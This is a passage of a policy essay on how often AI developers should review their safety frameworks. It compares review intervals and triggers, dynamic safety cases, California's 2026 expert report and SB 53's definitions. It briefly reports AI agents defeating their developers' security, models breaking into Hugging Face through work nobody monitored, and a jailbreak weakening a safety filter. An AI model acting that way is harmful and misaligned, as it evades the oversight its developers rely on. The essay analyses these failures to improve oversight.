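A company can meet the duty to review its framework each year without changing anything. Critics may object to this, but it is a problem only if the framework needed changing. A rule that required an edit every year would mostly produce edits made only to comply. A dated public note on the review would be more useful.

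Reviewing a framework also gives a company a chance to weaken it, and more frequent reviews would give it more chances. The best-known example of such weakening is Anthropic dropping its pledge to pause, which Nathan Calvin complained about. Anthropic says some of its old promises were too rigid to be useful, and it may be right about particular ones. One remedy would be to let companies tighten a rule at once but require them to publish a looser rule, with their reasons, 30 days before it takes effect. California currently lets a company change its framework first and explain the change later.

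### The alternatives

The table compares the main designs, assuming that changes arrive evenly. For designs with triggers, it also assumes that the company recognises half of the relevant events and takes a month to assess each one.

| Design | Average wait | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly date alone | 6 months | Slow |
| Every six months | 3 months | Twice as many reviews |
| Every three months | 1.5 months | Little time to act on one review before the next |
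| At each major model | Depends on launches | Misses changes between launches |
| Yearly date plus triggers (the EU form) | 3.5 months | The company decides whether a trigger has occurred |
| Six-monthly date plus triggers | 2 months | Same, but missed events wait less |
| Continuously updated safety arguments | Days, for whatever the company measures | Blind to whatever it doesn't measure |

Suppose a company reviews its framework every year and also whenever it recognises a relevant event. If it recognises half of these events, the average wait between an event and a review is the same as if it reviewed every seven months without triggers. Recognising 80% of them cuts the wait to two months, the same as reviewing every four months, but most companies track outside changes too poorly to do that. A company that recognises only half can also get the wait down to two months by moving its fixed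 reviews to every six months. Lawmakers should therefore shorten the interval if they doubt that developers will admit to triggers, but can leave it at a year if they trust developers or have a regulator able to check.

American aviation rules set inspections by both date and use. A small plane that carries paying passengers needs an inspection every year and another after every 100 hours of flying. Flying hours are easy to count, but nobody has found an equally simple unit for the changes that matter to an AI company.

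**The law could require a review before each major model release.** Amodei's proposals come closest to this, along with several bipartisan bills in Congress that would require evaluations before a model's release. None of those bills has become law, according to Tam's *United States*. A rule like this would helpfully make companies examine a risk before taking it. But companies launch something almost every month, so the rule would have to apply only to "major" models, and companies would argue about what counts as major. It would also miss cases like the newer version of Mythos Preview, which did better on AISI's tests without being a new release.

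A more serious drawback of reviewing the framework at launch is that a company has the most to gain from a looser threshold then. CSET argued for setting risk tiers in advance because this prevents such late adjustments. It would be safer to apply the existing framework at each launch and reconsider it at some other time.

Amodei's outline also includes a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop more advanced ones. That would give reviewers time to study the model's capabilities before its successors arrive. At the fastest doubling time, 90 days is about one doubling, so the wait would be long enough to matter, although the rule would probably also change the pace that METR measures.

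In other industries, companies usually write a safety case, an argument that a system is acceptably safe, before the system goes into use, and they seldom update it. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to keep the argument current, using methods borrowed from self-driving cars. The developer would break the argument into claims that software can check and attach indicators to those that might stop being true. When an indicator crosses its limit, the software would flag the claim and everything that depends on it, and staff would revise the argument. The paper tries the approach on a safety case template for hacking capabilities.

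Suppose a company's case for releasing a model depends on a filter that blocks at least 95% of dangerous requests. The company tests the filter every week, and after someone publishes a new jailbreak, the figure falls to 88%. The company learns that week that the filter no longer meets the 95% threshold. With only a yearly review, it might not have found out until December.

A dynamic safety case works only for things a company has thought to measure. The models that broke into Hugging Face were doing work that OpenAI wasn't monitoring, so no indicator would have changed. Staff could also respond to a failed claim by lowering the limit from 95% to 85%. Critics fear the same loosening in a yearly review, but here it would be faster and harder to see. Someone also still has to decide periodically whether the safety case makes the right argument for a model, because the method only tracks whether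 that argument still holds.

A company could set a separate review date for each threshold, based on how close its models are to crossing it. In the earlier hacking example, a model was eight months from its threshold and the company needed six months to build the security, so it had only two months to decide. A threshold that no model will approach for three years can wait for the yearly review, as can rules about committees and record-keeping. This takes much less work than reviewing the whole framework every quarter, and nothing in the state laws or the EU Code prevents it. It is probably the best use of limited staff, provided that someone still reads the whole document once a year to look for problems in the parts everyone assumed were fine.

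### What California's experts recommended

In September 2026, Governor Newsom asked four experts to recommend updates to California's AI safety laws. They were Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and three professors, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI products, as well as AI agents defeating their developers' security.

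The state's Government Operations Agency consulted them and wrote the report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. It is dated 16 November, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, and Newsom announced it two days later. Two of its proposals would change what a yearly review is for. The Governor of California summarises them as follows:

- The state, not the companies, would set baseline standards that all AI companies must follow.
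- Companies would have to undergo independent safety testing and verification through all stages of training, development and deployment.

State standards would write a required level of protection into law, as SB 1047 would have done, so a reviewer would no longer have to invent a test of adequacy. But a standard can fall behind the technology, as Bailey describes, so the state would have to review its own standards too.

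Ongoing testing would deal with the delay more directly than a shorter interval would. Licensed verifiers would turn the standards into testing procedures, carry out ongoing assessments and give regulators unredacted findings, UA.News reports. A verifier who noticed in March that every model was passing a test would not have to wait for the company's review in December. Similarly, under the report's proposed emergency shutdown power, the state's Office of Emergency Services would have to investigate after each shutdown order, identify lessons and update its safety guidance. The state doesn't impose this kind of event-triggered requirement on developers.

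The testers may not be fully independent. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that they keep getting work, according to the news outlet CalMatters. The report therefore recommends that the state license auditors, have the power to revoke their licences, and consider assigning them to companies itself. It also recommends extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, some of whom might know whether a review took place.

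Under other proposals, the state could cap the use of AI to help build AI, and developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate their research. This kind of automation has no launch date, but if developers reported the figure regularly, a reviewer could see it rise from one quarter to the next without waiting for a company to announce that it had crossed a threshold.

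None of this is law. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December 2026, and a bill they pass in 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028. An ability that doubles every four months would grow about ninefold between those dates. The California Legislature's *SB 813* also gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to act on selecting and regulating licensed verifiers. The state's next steps would therefore take longer than the yearly review interval they are meant to improve on.

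The politics look favorable. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, though he didn't mention the yearly review. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, has won a seat in Congress and pledged to introduce AI safety legislation there. Tino Cuéllar, who helped lead Newsom's earlier working group and now runs Anthropic's global affairs, said the company was encouraged by the report's work on independent evaluation.

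Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, Common Dreams reports. If they are right that such systems can't be made safe, reviews would not be enough, however frequent.

### Reviewing the law's own definitions

From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must also assess each year whether SB 53's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" need updating. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025), the aim is for the definitions to reflect the latest developments in technology, scientific literature, and national and international standards. The law no longer gives developers this kind of instruction for their own reviews.

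The definitions could become outdated fairly quickly. Suppose better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability each year. A model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train in 2025 could then be matched in 2026 by one that took 10^26, which does not exceed the 10^26 threshold. A company that trained only the newer model would not be a frontier developer, so it would not need a framework or a review. Companies with larger models would still count. The gap would matter most for a laboratory that catches up with less computing power.

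The department's list omits some definitions that caused trouble in 2026, including those of "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident". The definition of "critical safety incident" may have kept the July break-ins out of California's incident reports. "Material modification", which decides when a company must publish its reasons for a change, has no definition to review. The November report's proposal to expand incident reporting would fill part of this gap if legislators acted on it.

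Legislators would also have to adopt any change the department recommends, because it can't change the definitions itself. New York and Illinois copied California's thresholds, but their laws would not automatically follow a change, so a company could end up as a large frontier developer in one state and not in another. Latham & Watkins advises companies just below the thresholds to start preparing early, partly because the definitions may move. Those companies should check the department's first assessment before assuming they have no review to plan for in 2027.
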